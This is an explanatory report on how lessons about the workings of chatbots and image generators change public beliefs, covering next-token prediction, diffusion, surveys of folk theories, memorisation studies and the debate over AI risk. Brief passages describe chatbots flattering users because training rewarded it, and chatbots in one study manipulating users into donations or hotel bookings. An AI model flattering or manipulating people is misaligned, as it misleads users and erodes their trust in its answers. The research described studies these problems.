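# How explanations of the way AI works change what people believe about it

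## What the explanations say and which beliefs they might change

Chatbots and image generators came into daily use within a few years, well before most of their users had any idea how they work. In response, people have produced many videos, articles and interactive web pages that show non-experts how the software turns a question into an answer or a description into a picture. These explanations might change how far people trust AI, whether they think it has a mind or intentions, and how dangerous they think it is. The effect is hard to predict because the same facts can push people in opposite directions. Someone who learns that a chatbot produces one likely word after another may conclude that there is no thought behind the words, or may marvel at how much such a process can do. Even a good explanation may change nothing if attitudes to a technology depend far more on personal experience,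 news coverage and general outlook than on knowledge of how it works.

A mechanistic explainer is material for non-experts that describes how an AI system produces its output or how its developers trained it. Guides to using AI and warnings about it are a separate genre, though many publications combine them with explanations. Mechanistic explainers have a large audience. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one video series, by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, has over 7.5 million views, and the paper's own interactive page has drawn more than 490,000 users.

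### How a language model writes

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, which takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) introduces the idea with a film script. A character asks an AI assistant a question, but someone has torn off the reply. If you had a machine that predicts the next word of any text, you could restore the reply by feeding in the script, adding the predicted word, and repeating. Chatbot makers do the same with a dialogue between a user and an assistant, inserting what the user has typed and having the model fill in the assistant's part.

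The units are tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. One of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), and other models split it differently. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds numbers that mark the token's place in the text. After that, the model only does arithmetic on vectors.

That arithmetic runs through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that almost all current language models use, each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The model computes three smaller vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the current vector.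 In Sanderson and Sun's example, the numbers for "bank" shift towards the sense of a riverbank when "river" and "jumped into" are nearby. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, and each comparison can pick up a different kind of relation. The second operation works on each vector separately and draws on patterns the model learned in training.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Scores can be any number, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

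p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … )

If the text so far is "The cat sat on the", there might be only three candidates for the next word, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Raising e to each score gives three numbers that add up to 11.21. The first is 7.39, so the first candidate's probability is 7.39 divided by 11.21, or 0.66.

| Candidate | Score | e^score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
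|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| sofa | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| roof | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The program then draws one token at random using these odds, so it picks "mat" about two times in three. The last two columns show a setting called temperature, the number by which the program divides all the scores before applying softmax. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and a high one makes the odds more even. People often describe temperature as a creativity dial, which Cho and colleagues count among the habits that make these models look magical or human. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, even though the model's arithmetic is the same each time.

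Next-token prediction is a cycle in which the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the program chooses one, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. It stops when the model produces a special end token. A chat window hides this cycle and shows only the finished reply.

A large model's predictions depend on hundreds of billions of numbers, which are set during training. The numbers start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. Developers then give the model a piece of text without its last word, compare its prediction with the true word, and use an algorithm to adjust every number slightly so that the true word becomes more probable. After trillions of examples, the model makes good predictions even on text it wasn't trained on. Sanderson and Sun stress that because nobody sets the numbers by hand, it is very hard to say why a model makes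 the exact predictions it does.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which are networks that have learned to remove noise from images. They make a new picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

To train one, developers take an existing picture and spoil it by a known amount. For a single pixel the recipe is

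x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · noise

Here x_0 is the pixel's original brightness, x_t is its value after t rounds of added noise, and the noise is a random number drawn from a bell curve. As noise is added, a falls from 1, when the picture is untouched, to almost 0, when it is almost entirely noise. The square roots keep the overall spread of values steady as noise replaces the picture.

If a bright pixel has x_0 = 0.8 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a = 0.25 and the noise is −0.4, then x_t = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4) = 0.400 − 0.346, or about 0.054, which is mid-grey. The network gets the noisy picture and has to estimate the noise in it. The developers added the noise, so they know the right answer and can correct the network. If its estimate is exactly −0.4, rearranging the formula recovers the original value: (0.054 + 0.346) / 0.5 = 0.8.

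An estimate of −0.3 would give 0.63 instead. Errors in the estimate matter more when there is more noise. At a = 0.01, the same error of 0.1 shifts the pixel by about 1.0, half the distance from black to white. A generator therefore removes a little noise at a time, making a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image after each step.

To generate a picture, the program starts with a canvas of random numbers, with no original underneath to recover. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. Because the network learned what noise looks like on top of real pictures, the result looks slightly more like a picture, and repeating these steps eventually produces one. In a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026), the researcher Sander Dieleman uses a photograph of a bunny to show the order in which features appear. A little noise hides the whiskers, but it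 takes much more to erase the silhouette. Generation reverses this process, so the silhouette appears first and the whiskers appear late.

The text prompt steers every step. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) explains that in Stable Diffusion, a separate network splits the prompt into tokens and turns them into vectors that carry information about images as well as words. The noise estimate depends on those vectors. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strictly the picture follows the prompt. The usual method makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. If the estimate for a pixel is −0.2 without the prompt and −0.3 with it, a scale of 7 gives −0.2 + 7 × (−0.1) = −0.9. At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect. Users of *Diffusion Explainer* can also compare near-identical prompts. Adding "pixar character" to a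 request for a cute bunny makes the animal more cartoonish and keeps its pose. The pixel example is simplified, because Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and enlarges it at the end.

A transformer is a design for a network and diffusion is a procedure for producing output, so one system can use both. OpenAI's video generator Sora does, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Introductions often contrast the two anyway. *What a load of noise*, a beginner's guide in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, says that diffusion models work very differently from transformers like ChatGPT. This helps newcomers, but it is more accurate to contrast building a text one token at a time with refining a whole picture at once. Neither procedure includes a step that looks up a stored sentence or pastes in a stored photograph, though many people who haven't been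 taught how these systems work assume there is one.

### What "it predicts the next word" leaves out

In the year after ChatGPT's release, Understanding AI's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* observed that most people who had heard anything about the technology had heard that it learns to predict the next word, and that explanations tended to stop there. That description is still correct, but it has become a thin account of the products people use in 2026, for four reasons.

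Post-training is the oldest of them. After its first training, a model continues text as the internet might, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on example answers that it learns to imitate and then on human ratings. In the rating stage, people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the first model is rewarded for answers the second scores highly. More recently, developers have added rewards for success at tasks, such as writing code that runs or getting a sum right. The finished chatbot's probabilities therefore describe what its training rewarded rather than what a typical writer would say next. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) attributes one side effect, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to human raters and preference models sometimes favouring a flattering answer over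 a true one.

Many systems now reason before they answer, generating a long run of intermediate steps to work through a problem and check the work. These steps are made of tokens like any others, and the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the earlier steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, says these systems perform particularly well in mathematics, coding and science. It also says that earlier gains in ability came largely from bigger models and more training data, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. An explainer that covers only initial training therefore leaves out increasingly important sources of improvement.

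One of the cards that accompany the educational jigsaw puzzle in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (Padovani and Nissim, 2026) explains that web search changes where an answer comes from. Once training ends, the model cannot find its sources again, and its answer comes from probabilities alone. The surrounding software can run a search, but the results may not agree with what the model would have produced unaided. A user who has learned that chatbots never look anything up is now wrong about most of the big products.

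The largest omission is agents, systems that act through tools with limited human supervision. The model writes text in a fixed format, which the surrounding software treats as a command to open a page, run a program or send a message. The software then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The core step is still predicting tokens, but mistakes can be much more serious, because a badly chosen token in a command can delete a file, whereas in an essay it only makes a phrase clumsy. Wang and Kantarcioglu's plain-language account for ordinary users is still unusual in covering agents, along with their memory, search engines and tools.

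### Five things an explainer can describe

Explanations of "how AI works" can cover different subjects. Some describe the architecture, meaning the layout of the network and the steps from input to output. Some describe the training data and objective, meaning which texts or pictures the developers used and what they adjusted the network to get right. Others cover post-training. Others explain the internal representations, meaning what the numbers inside a trained network have come to stand for. An explanation may also describe the product built around the model, with its hidden instructions, memory, search, tools and filters.

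Internal representations are the hardest of these to picture, and few public explainers cover them. PatchLens, a web page by Lincroft and colleagues, does. A learner enters the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", for which the model predicts "Rome", and a second prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The page translates the vector at each layer into the tokens closest to it. Halfway through the computation, the closest token to the vector for "Tower" is "France", and "Paris" is third. If the learner drags that vector into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This is direct evidence that the vector carried the location and that the model used it. The translation alone would be weaker evidence, as Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge, because later layers may overwrite or not use the information in a vector. The exercise teaches something about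 the system that no diagram of attention conveys, and it could conceivably leave learners with a different impression of what goes on inside.

Two of the most popular explainers show how uneven the coverage is. Sanderson and Sun explain the architecture and the training objective well. They give post-training one short passage on how workers flag unhelpful or problematic predictions and how their corrections change the model, and they touch on internal representations with the riverbank example. Their November 2024 lesson does not cover reasoning before answering, web search or agents. Transformer Explainer is narrower. Its six learning objectives, chosen with the help of machine-learning instructors, all concern architecture and the choice of tokens: generating one token at a time, the overall architecture, turning text into vectors, attention, the second operation in each layer, and the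 final probabilities with settings such as temperature. The page runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because it fits in a browser and resembles its successors in design. Visitors get an accurate picture of a program that continues text, but learn little about how such a program becomes an AI assistant.

The choice of what to explain is more contentious for image generators, because artists' complaints about style theft mainly concern the training pictures. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out how developers trained Stable Diffusion to keep their page accessible, and one participant in their study did find the fuller blog post used for comparison overwhelming. AI4K12's *DiffusionDemo Activity Guide*, written for schools, begins by telling pupils that the network came from exposure to many pairs of texts and images. Someone could therefore complete a sound lesson on diffusion without hearing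 the fact that bears on copyright, depending on which lesson they took. For text, *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, centres on the initial training, as the AI4K12 guide does for images.

Explanations also differ in what they teach besides the mechanism. Wang and Kantarcioglu cover every subject except internal representations within a few paragraphs, then turn to invented facts, bias, flattery, overreliance, isolation and leaks of private data. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act as a model in training by predicting tokens, imitating example answers and picking the better of two replies. The exercises also included lessons about persuasion and manipulation. Adding such warnings may be sensible teaching, but it makes the results harder to interpret, since a change in the learners'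 views could come from the mechanism or from the warnings.

### The beliefs in question and how researchers measure them

The learner's mental model, the working picture they use to predict what a system will do, is the belief closest to the lesson itself. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example of a mistake that matters. Programmers keep a list of files that their version-control software should skip, often because the files hold passwords. Someone who believes that a coding agent skips them too may unknowingly send those secrets to an outside company. Researchers study mental models through interviews, drawings, card sorting and thinking aloud, or by asking people to teach the system to someone else or predict its next move. Sanchez and colleagues complain that each method relies on a different idea of what a mental model is,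 which makes results hard to compare, and that many authors use the term interchangeably with "folk theory". A folk theory is better understood as one kind of mental model, widely shared among non-experts and formed without instruction.

Studies of teaching often also report AI literacy, meaning knowledge and skills related to AI. Some test it and others ask people to rate themselves, but people who rate themselves highly are not always knowledgeable.

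Mind attribution is how far a person says a system can think, intend, feel or be conscious. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, measured it by asking 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers fell into three groups. Cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12. It is hard to show that an explainer lowers belief in machine feelings, because the emotional and bodily ratings are already too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much further. This is known as a floor effect.

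In another survey, cited by a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 67% of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. This is compatible with the low average above, because "some level" includes everyone who chose anything higher than the lowest answer, and many of them may have chosen the next one up. The same paper treats felt experience and intelligence as separate dimensions of mind attribution. A person can believe that a chatbot reasons but feels nothing, so a single question about whether AI "has a mind" combines two beliefs.

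Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system. Chen and colleagues measured it with one seven-point question about the outputs of language models. Reliance is how often people act on a system's answers, whatever trust they state. In a follow-up with 604 participants, Chen and colleagues asked factual questions that few people could answer from memory, showed a chatbot's response to each, and recorded how often the participant's final answer matched it. The answers matched about 75% of the time. Because high reliance is good only if the answers are reliable, the researchers made some of the responses contradict themselves.

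Risk perception is how likely and how serious a person thinks harms from AI are, to themselves or to society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, fabricated information, loss of human control over AI systems, lost jobs and weakened critical thinking. Someone may worry about jobs and dismiss loss of control, or the reverse, and a general question about concern would not show the difference. A lesson on next-token prediction would more plausibly affect views on fabricated information than on employment.

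Experiments show that an explanation can change one of these outcomes without changing another. Before asking their questions, Chen and colleagues showed participants either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text. Compared with no video, it did not change ratings of the models' mental capacities, but its viewers felt more positive about the models (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale). In the follow-up, it did not change overall reliance, but its viewers went along with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, against 62% across all participants. The companion video raised ratings of mental capacities to 2.76, from an average of 2.40 in the other groups, but did not increase trust, which was lower among its viewers than among those who saw the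 tool video.

Fan and colleagues compared their training game with an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and found that the two groups differed more clearly in behavior than in stated trust. Stated trust fell by 0.43 points among players and 0.37 among viewers, a difference too small to tell from chance. When a chatbot then tried to get a donation, extract money or promote a particular hotel, the players had 42% lower odds than the viewers of going along with it. This second result only just reached statistical significance in a sample of 274, so it needs repeating.

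A similar separation appears in a study that involved no teaching. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. A model's apparent competence predicted how far people trusted it but not how human they thought it was, while its warmth predicted both. These are associations, and an experiment might not confirm them. If one did, an explainer that lowered people's estimate of a chatbot's competence could reduce their trust in it without changing its warm manner or their impression of a person behind it.

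## What people believe about chatbots and image generators before they are taught

How much an explanation changes people's beliefs about AI depends partly on what they believed beforehand. The best figures for the American public come from August 2025, when the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults. Searchlight focused its analysis on attitudes to AI but released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Punya Mishra, 2026) uses that data to tabulate the answers about how the technology works.

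When asked how a chatbot responds to a prompt, 45% of respondents thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% correctly thought it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. The share of correct answers was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, but respondents weren't guessing at random, since nearly half chose the same wrong answer.

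Using chatbots made no difference to what people believed about how a reply is produced. Among regular users, 27% chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and graduates did better on that question, so people who use chatbots may know more about how they are trained without understanding any better how they produce a reply.

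The survey also asked about hallucinations, the usual term for false claims that a chatbot states confidently. About half (51%) knew what the word meant, and 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. People can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the term, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Mishra also argues that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust them too much, since a database suggests verified facts. That is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it without a comparison of how much people who gave different answers trust chatbots.

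### Magic, search and word-guessing

Interviews let people explain chatbots in their own words instead of choosing from a list. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, some of whom drew what happens to a message after they send it. Four described something close to magic, in which text goes in and text comes out, with no account of what happens in between. Eight imagined a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds. One of the eight assumed that humans help with the replies. Six, all with technical backgrounds, held what the researchers call the "stochastic parrot" view, after a critics' nickname for programs that string words together by probability. They understood that a single trained model produces each word from the user's message and the words so far, which is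 essentially right.

ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and other early studies found similar ideas. Several participants in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) believed that a chatbot was summarising the top results of the web search they had also been using, which was mostly untrue. Others did not know where its answers came from. Four interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data. More recently, CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, which interviewed people who use chatbots at least weekly, again found that few had deep knowledge of how chatbots work, though attitudes were generally positive.

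A folk theory can contradict itself. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 26 middle-school girls, who compared ChatGPT to Google and to "an advanced Alexa" but also expected it to calculate like a calculator. The researchers call this a pastiche, a mental model that combines several pictures that may conflict. The girls judged screenshots of real ChatGPT answers, and in 59% of their verdicts on the three wrong ones, they accepted the answer as correct. Numbered steps and precise dates impressed them. One of the wrong answers was to a long multiplication, which shocked a girl who had thought ChatGPT couldn't make a mistake in maths. In the session where some girls worked out the multiplication themselves, 36% accepted ChatGPT's result, compared with 67% in the other session. Expecting a chatbot to calculate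 like a calculator would mislead them less today, because many chatbots can use a program to do arithmetic.

As chatbots gained connections to other services, people also had to form beliefs about the product around the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to start booking a hotel through Google's Gemini and through ChatGPT, using invented personal details, and then to draw where the data went. For Gemini, four thought the chatbot handled the booking itself and passed the details on to Google, four saw it as an interface to Google, and four thought it was Google itself. The other nine drew it as a go-between that dealt directly with the hotel service, and left Google out. For ChatGPT, which used the travel site Expedia, all 21 drew a go-between and left OpenAI out.

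Participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their simpler picture of it. Google's reputation may also have played a part, since one participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of the company's privacy record. A lesson on attention or next-token prediction would not correct these drawings, because the mistake is about which companies receive the data. An explainer would have to cover the product to correct that.

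### Where the wrong answers are partly right

The database answer described the products on sale in August 2025 more accurately than the survey's scoring suggests. As Gizmodo notes, chatbots with web search fetch pages as they answer, so a respondent who chose "looking up" over "guessing" after watching ChatGPT list its sources was describing something it actually does. The four percentages add up to 100, so respondents evidently had to pick one answer and could not say that the software searches and the model then predicts words.

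The phrase "exact answer" is still wrong, because the model writes new text from the pages it retrieves, and that text can differ from them. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight search tools on identifying news articles, and together they got more than 60% of the queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. The tools date from around early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the results do show that a system can look something up and still get it wrong, which people who hold the database theory have no reason to expect.

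Other options that are unpopular or marked "incorrect" are also partly true. Post-training does use example answers that people wrote, though people did not type in answers to millions of questions for a chatbot to store. Companies do write hidden instructions that shape the replies, though programmers don't write rules for composing sentences. Company staff may read some conversations afterwards, though no person writes each reply. A survey that marks each of these beliefs as entirely wrong will overstate how much people have to unlearn.

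The magic theory makes no specific claim about how AI works, so someone who holds it has no basis for expecting one kind of mistake over another and can read anything into a strange reply, including something alarming. The "parrot" theory is accurate about the basic step, but the nickname can mislead if it suggests that a model only repeats sentences it has seen, since most of what a chatbot writes is new. Models do sometimes reproduce training text. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees typed a classmate's name into a programming assistant, and it filled in the classmate's school ID.

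### Pictures found, pasted or learned

People explain image generators much as they explain chatbots, mainly as a kind of search. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 35 visitors to a university open evening in Finland in October 2022, when only a third of them had tried such a tool. Thirteen thought the system retrieves pictures as a search engine does, and 11 mentioned combining existing pictures. One imagined it taking a photo of a vase on a table and swapping in a cat. Eight had some grasp of the process, but only four distinguished training from generation. Without that distinction, "the AI uses people's pictures" sounds like something that happens each time a user generates an image.

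The same ideas appear among people who make images seriously. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, studied 17 artists and hobbyists, most of whom had used image generators. Ten agreed beforehand that they understood how the generators work inside. Five of the 17 said the AI searches for online images and combines them, and another five said it retrieves results from an existing dataset. The group was small and the fieldwork ended in summer 2025, but the result fits the Searchlight finding that use alone doesn't teach people how the technology works.

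Zhang and Li (2024), in *Confrontation or Acceptance*, interviewed 20 first-year students at an art college. Eight believed that AI copies patches of its training pictures into a new one, a view known as "stitched corpses". These students strongly opposed AI art, which they saw as mechanically and inhumanly piecing together other people's work. The other 12 thought that the system learns patterns and makes new ones by imitating them. Sixteen of the 20 thought that the picture appears all at once, and did not know that the system produces it by repeatedly removing noise.

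Zhang and Li suggest that the false theory caused the hostility, but they interviewed students at only one point in time, so students who already disliked AI art may instead have adopted the least flattering account of it. Belief in some kind of recombination also doesn't lead everyone to reject the result. Five students in the same study thought that AI collages and trims existing styles and found the results inspiring.

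### When an image generator does copy

Simple arithmetic counts against the retrieval theory. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) examined a version of Stable Diffusion that had 890 million internal numbers and had learned from 160 million pictures. That leaves between five and six numbers per picture, whereas a colour image of the size they generated (512 by 512 pixels) takes 786,432. The network therefore can't store every picture it was shown, but it can retain a few very well, and the researchers set out to find them.

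The researchers chose the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates in the data and ran each picture's caption through the model 500 times. Different random starts normally produce different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised something. The researchers recovered 94 training pictures from the 175 million generated images by a strict pixel-by-pixel measure, or 109 when they also judged by eye. For instance, entering the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz produced a near-copy of her Wikipedia portrait. A request for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable likeness, but this did not count because it matched no particular training photo.

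Stable Diffusion reproduced about one in 3,200 of the pictures tried, and these were the pictures it was most likely to reproduce. Most of those it reproduced had appeared in the training data at least 100 times, and 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Google's Imagen, a larger model, also reproduced three of 500 highly unusual pictures that had each appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

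In theory, it is surprising that diffusion models do anything but copy their training pictures. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts with what a perfect noise remover would do. At each step, it would estimate which training picture the noisy image probably came from and move the image towards that picture. Suppose the training set is two one-pixel pictures, with brightness 0.8 and −0.6, and the noisy pixel is at 0.3. Under heavy noise (a = 0.25 in the earlier formula), the probability that it came from the brighter picture is only 56%. When little noise remains (a = 0.9), the probability is 94%. Each move towards a picture makes that picture a more likely origin, which strengthens the next move, and the process ends in an exact copy.

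Real networks avoid this because they are imperfect. The simple networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied use only a small neighbourhood around each pixel, so different parts of the image come to resemble different training pictures. The result is a new image made of small patches that match where they meet. The theory predicted the networks' outputs closely, with a typical r² (the share of variation it accounts for) of about 0.95. It also explains the extra limbs in AI pictures, since a network that uses too small a neighbourhood can't keep track of the total number of limbs.

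This supports the art students' theory more than most explainers do. Generated images can be made of patches from training pictures, at least in small networks that make tiny images. But the networks produce those patches by removing noise, not by cutting up stored originals. The theory also fits less well when a network has attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another. In networks with attention, the typical r² fell to 0.77, and the outputs showed more coherent objects. Large commercial generators use attention, so "stitched corpses" probably describes them less well.

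Image generators have continued to copy training pictures since 2023. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes near-identical reproductions from different random starts and notes that nobody has fully explained them. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some captions reproduce a training picture after a single step of noise removal. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (March 2026) still counted memorisation among the copyright and privacy risks of the best generators, and proposed varying the captions during training to reduce it. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (August 2026) uses the flaw to help prove who owns a model, with prompts that make the model produce nearly the same image every time. How often copying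 happens depends heavily on the model, its training and its data, so the 2023 counts can't be assumed to hold for a current product.

### What a correction could change

Each belief gives people different expectations. The table sets out what someone who held it consistently ought to think, though real people often don't.

| Belief | Why it makes mistakes | What happens to private details | Does it copy? | Whose intentions are involved? |
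|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's magic | No particular reason | No particular expectation | No view | Could be anyone's, or its own |
| It looks answers up | The source was wrong, old or missing | They stay private unless someone adds them to the database | Yes, from its sources | Those of whoever wrote the source |
| It follows a script | The scriptwriter slipped up | They don't affect other people's answers | Only from the script | The company's |
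| A person writes the answers | The person was careless or lying | A stranger reads them | As people do | The writer's |
| It predicts words | A likely wording was false | They may resurface if developers train on them | Usually not, but sometimes word for word | Open to dispute |
| It pastes pictures together | The pieces don't fit | Part of a private photo could turn up | Always | The company's, in taking the art |
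| It removes noise using learned patterns | Details go wrong, such as extra limbs | A near-copy could appear, most likely of a much-repeated picture | Usually not, but sometimes closely | Open to dispute |

An accurate explanation would most change expectations about errors among people who think the AI looks up its answers. Their belief gives them reason to worry about obscure or recent topics, where a source might be missing, but not about an invented reference to an ordinary-sounding paper. The same belief can lead people to blame themselves for bad pictures. Liu and colleagues quote three participants who blamed their prompts for disappointing images, and all three held one of the retrieval theories. To someone who thinks the AI is a search engine, a bad result suggests a bad search term. Someone who knew that each picture starts from different random noise might just run the prompt again.

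Correcting the belief that image generators copy could weaken the charge that every picture they make is a collage of stolen pieces. But all 20 of Zhang and Li's students, including the 12 who believed that generators use learned patterns, thought that developers had trained on artists' work without permission. Learning how generators make pictures by removing noise would not answer that objection, because it concerns where the training pictures came from. It would also be inaccurate to teach that generators never reproduce a picture.

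There is a little direct evidence about privacy, because Zhang and colleagues corrected some of their interviewees during the interviews. Eight of the 19 believed that ChatGPT uses people's messages only to judge whether its answers were good. One of them couldn't see how a postcode she had typed might appear in a later reply. Only three interviewees raised the risk that a model could memorise users' messages and repeat them to others, so the interviewers explained it to the other 16. Four were surprised and became more worried, and three of those said they might change what they share. Most of the others stayed unconcerned. Some said they had never typed anything sensitive, and one thought that strangers couldn't tell whether leaked details were true. Two of the eight who believed their messages served only as feedback still found the risk too abstract to picture after the explanation.

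## Two opposite conclusions drawn from the same mechanism

Linguists, philosophers and engineers who agree that a language model computes probabilities for the next token disagree sharply about what people should conclude from this. Some think that anyone who understands it should stop seeing a mind in the chatbot, trust its factual claims less, and drop fears borrowed from science fiction. Others think that understanding how the model came to produce those probabilities should make people more worried.

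### The case for reassurance

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the nickname "stochastic parrot". It argues that listeners combine the words they hear with what they and the speaker both know to work out what the speaker wanted to get across. Readers do the same with authors they have never met, by forming a rough picture of the person behind the text. On this account, a language model has nothing to get across. It is trained on word forms, and its training never involves sharing a thought with a listener, so people who read its output supply both the meaning and the imagined author themselves.

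In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) still uses a thought experiment from 2020 in which an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable that carries messages between two people. The octopus becomes good at imitating their replies, but it never encounters the things they write about, so it learns only which patterns of signals follow which.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) applies similar thinking to factual questions. Shanahan argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both that question and the historical one. But the model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about Frodo's return home with "the Shire", in the same way. The basic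 computation does not distinguish the fact about the world from the fact about a novel or the wording of a rhyme.

Shanahan argues that knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing about the world. A model may in some sense know that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. It can equally well know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though those words state no fact. A person who doubts an answer about Burundi can look at a map or ask someone who has been there. A model on its own can't check its words against anything outside them, which is a reason to trust it less on facts.

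Shanahan also argues that people can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because every step of its computation corresponds to a valid step of logic. A language model's argument may be just as good, but it lacks that guarantee. To trust it fully, someone would have to look inside the model and find a process that follows logic in the same way. Models reason far better now than they did in 2022, and a good record is a reason for confidence, though a different kind of reason from a guarantee.

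Wang and Kantarcioglu explain next-word prediction to help ordinary users understand the limits of chatbots. They name the random choice of words as one cause of invented facts. Because better prompts can't remove the problem, they tell users to check anything that matters against other sources.

The advice to drop certain fears is based on where those fears came from. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers who talk about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with fiction, from Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots to Isaac Asimov's stories. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 where everyone was first asked for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such estimates as fantasy that distracts from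 harm to actual people, such as wrongful arrests and fake nude images of schoolgirls.

Bender and three co-authors of the parrot paper had already objected to such fears in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development. In their reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blamed the real harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the statement's objection to talk of imagined "powerful digital minds". The notes to Bender and Hanna's 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, still describe a senator's interest in existential risk as a descent into "doomerism". Bender and Hanna want people to worry less about what machines might decide to do and more about what companies and governments do with them, but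 none of these criticisms claims that AI is safe.

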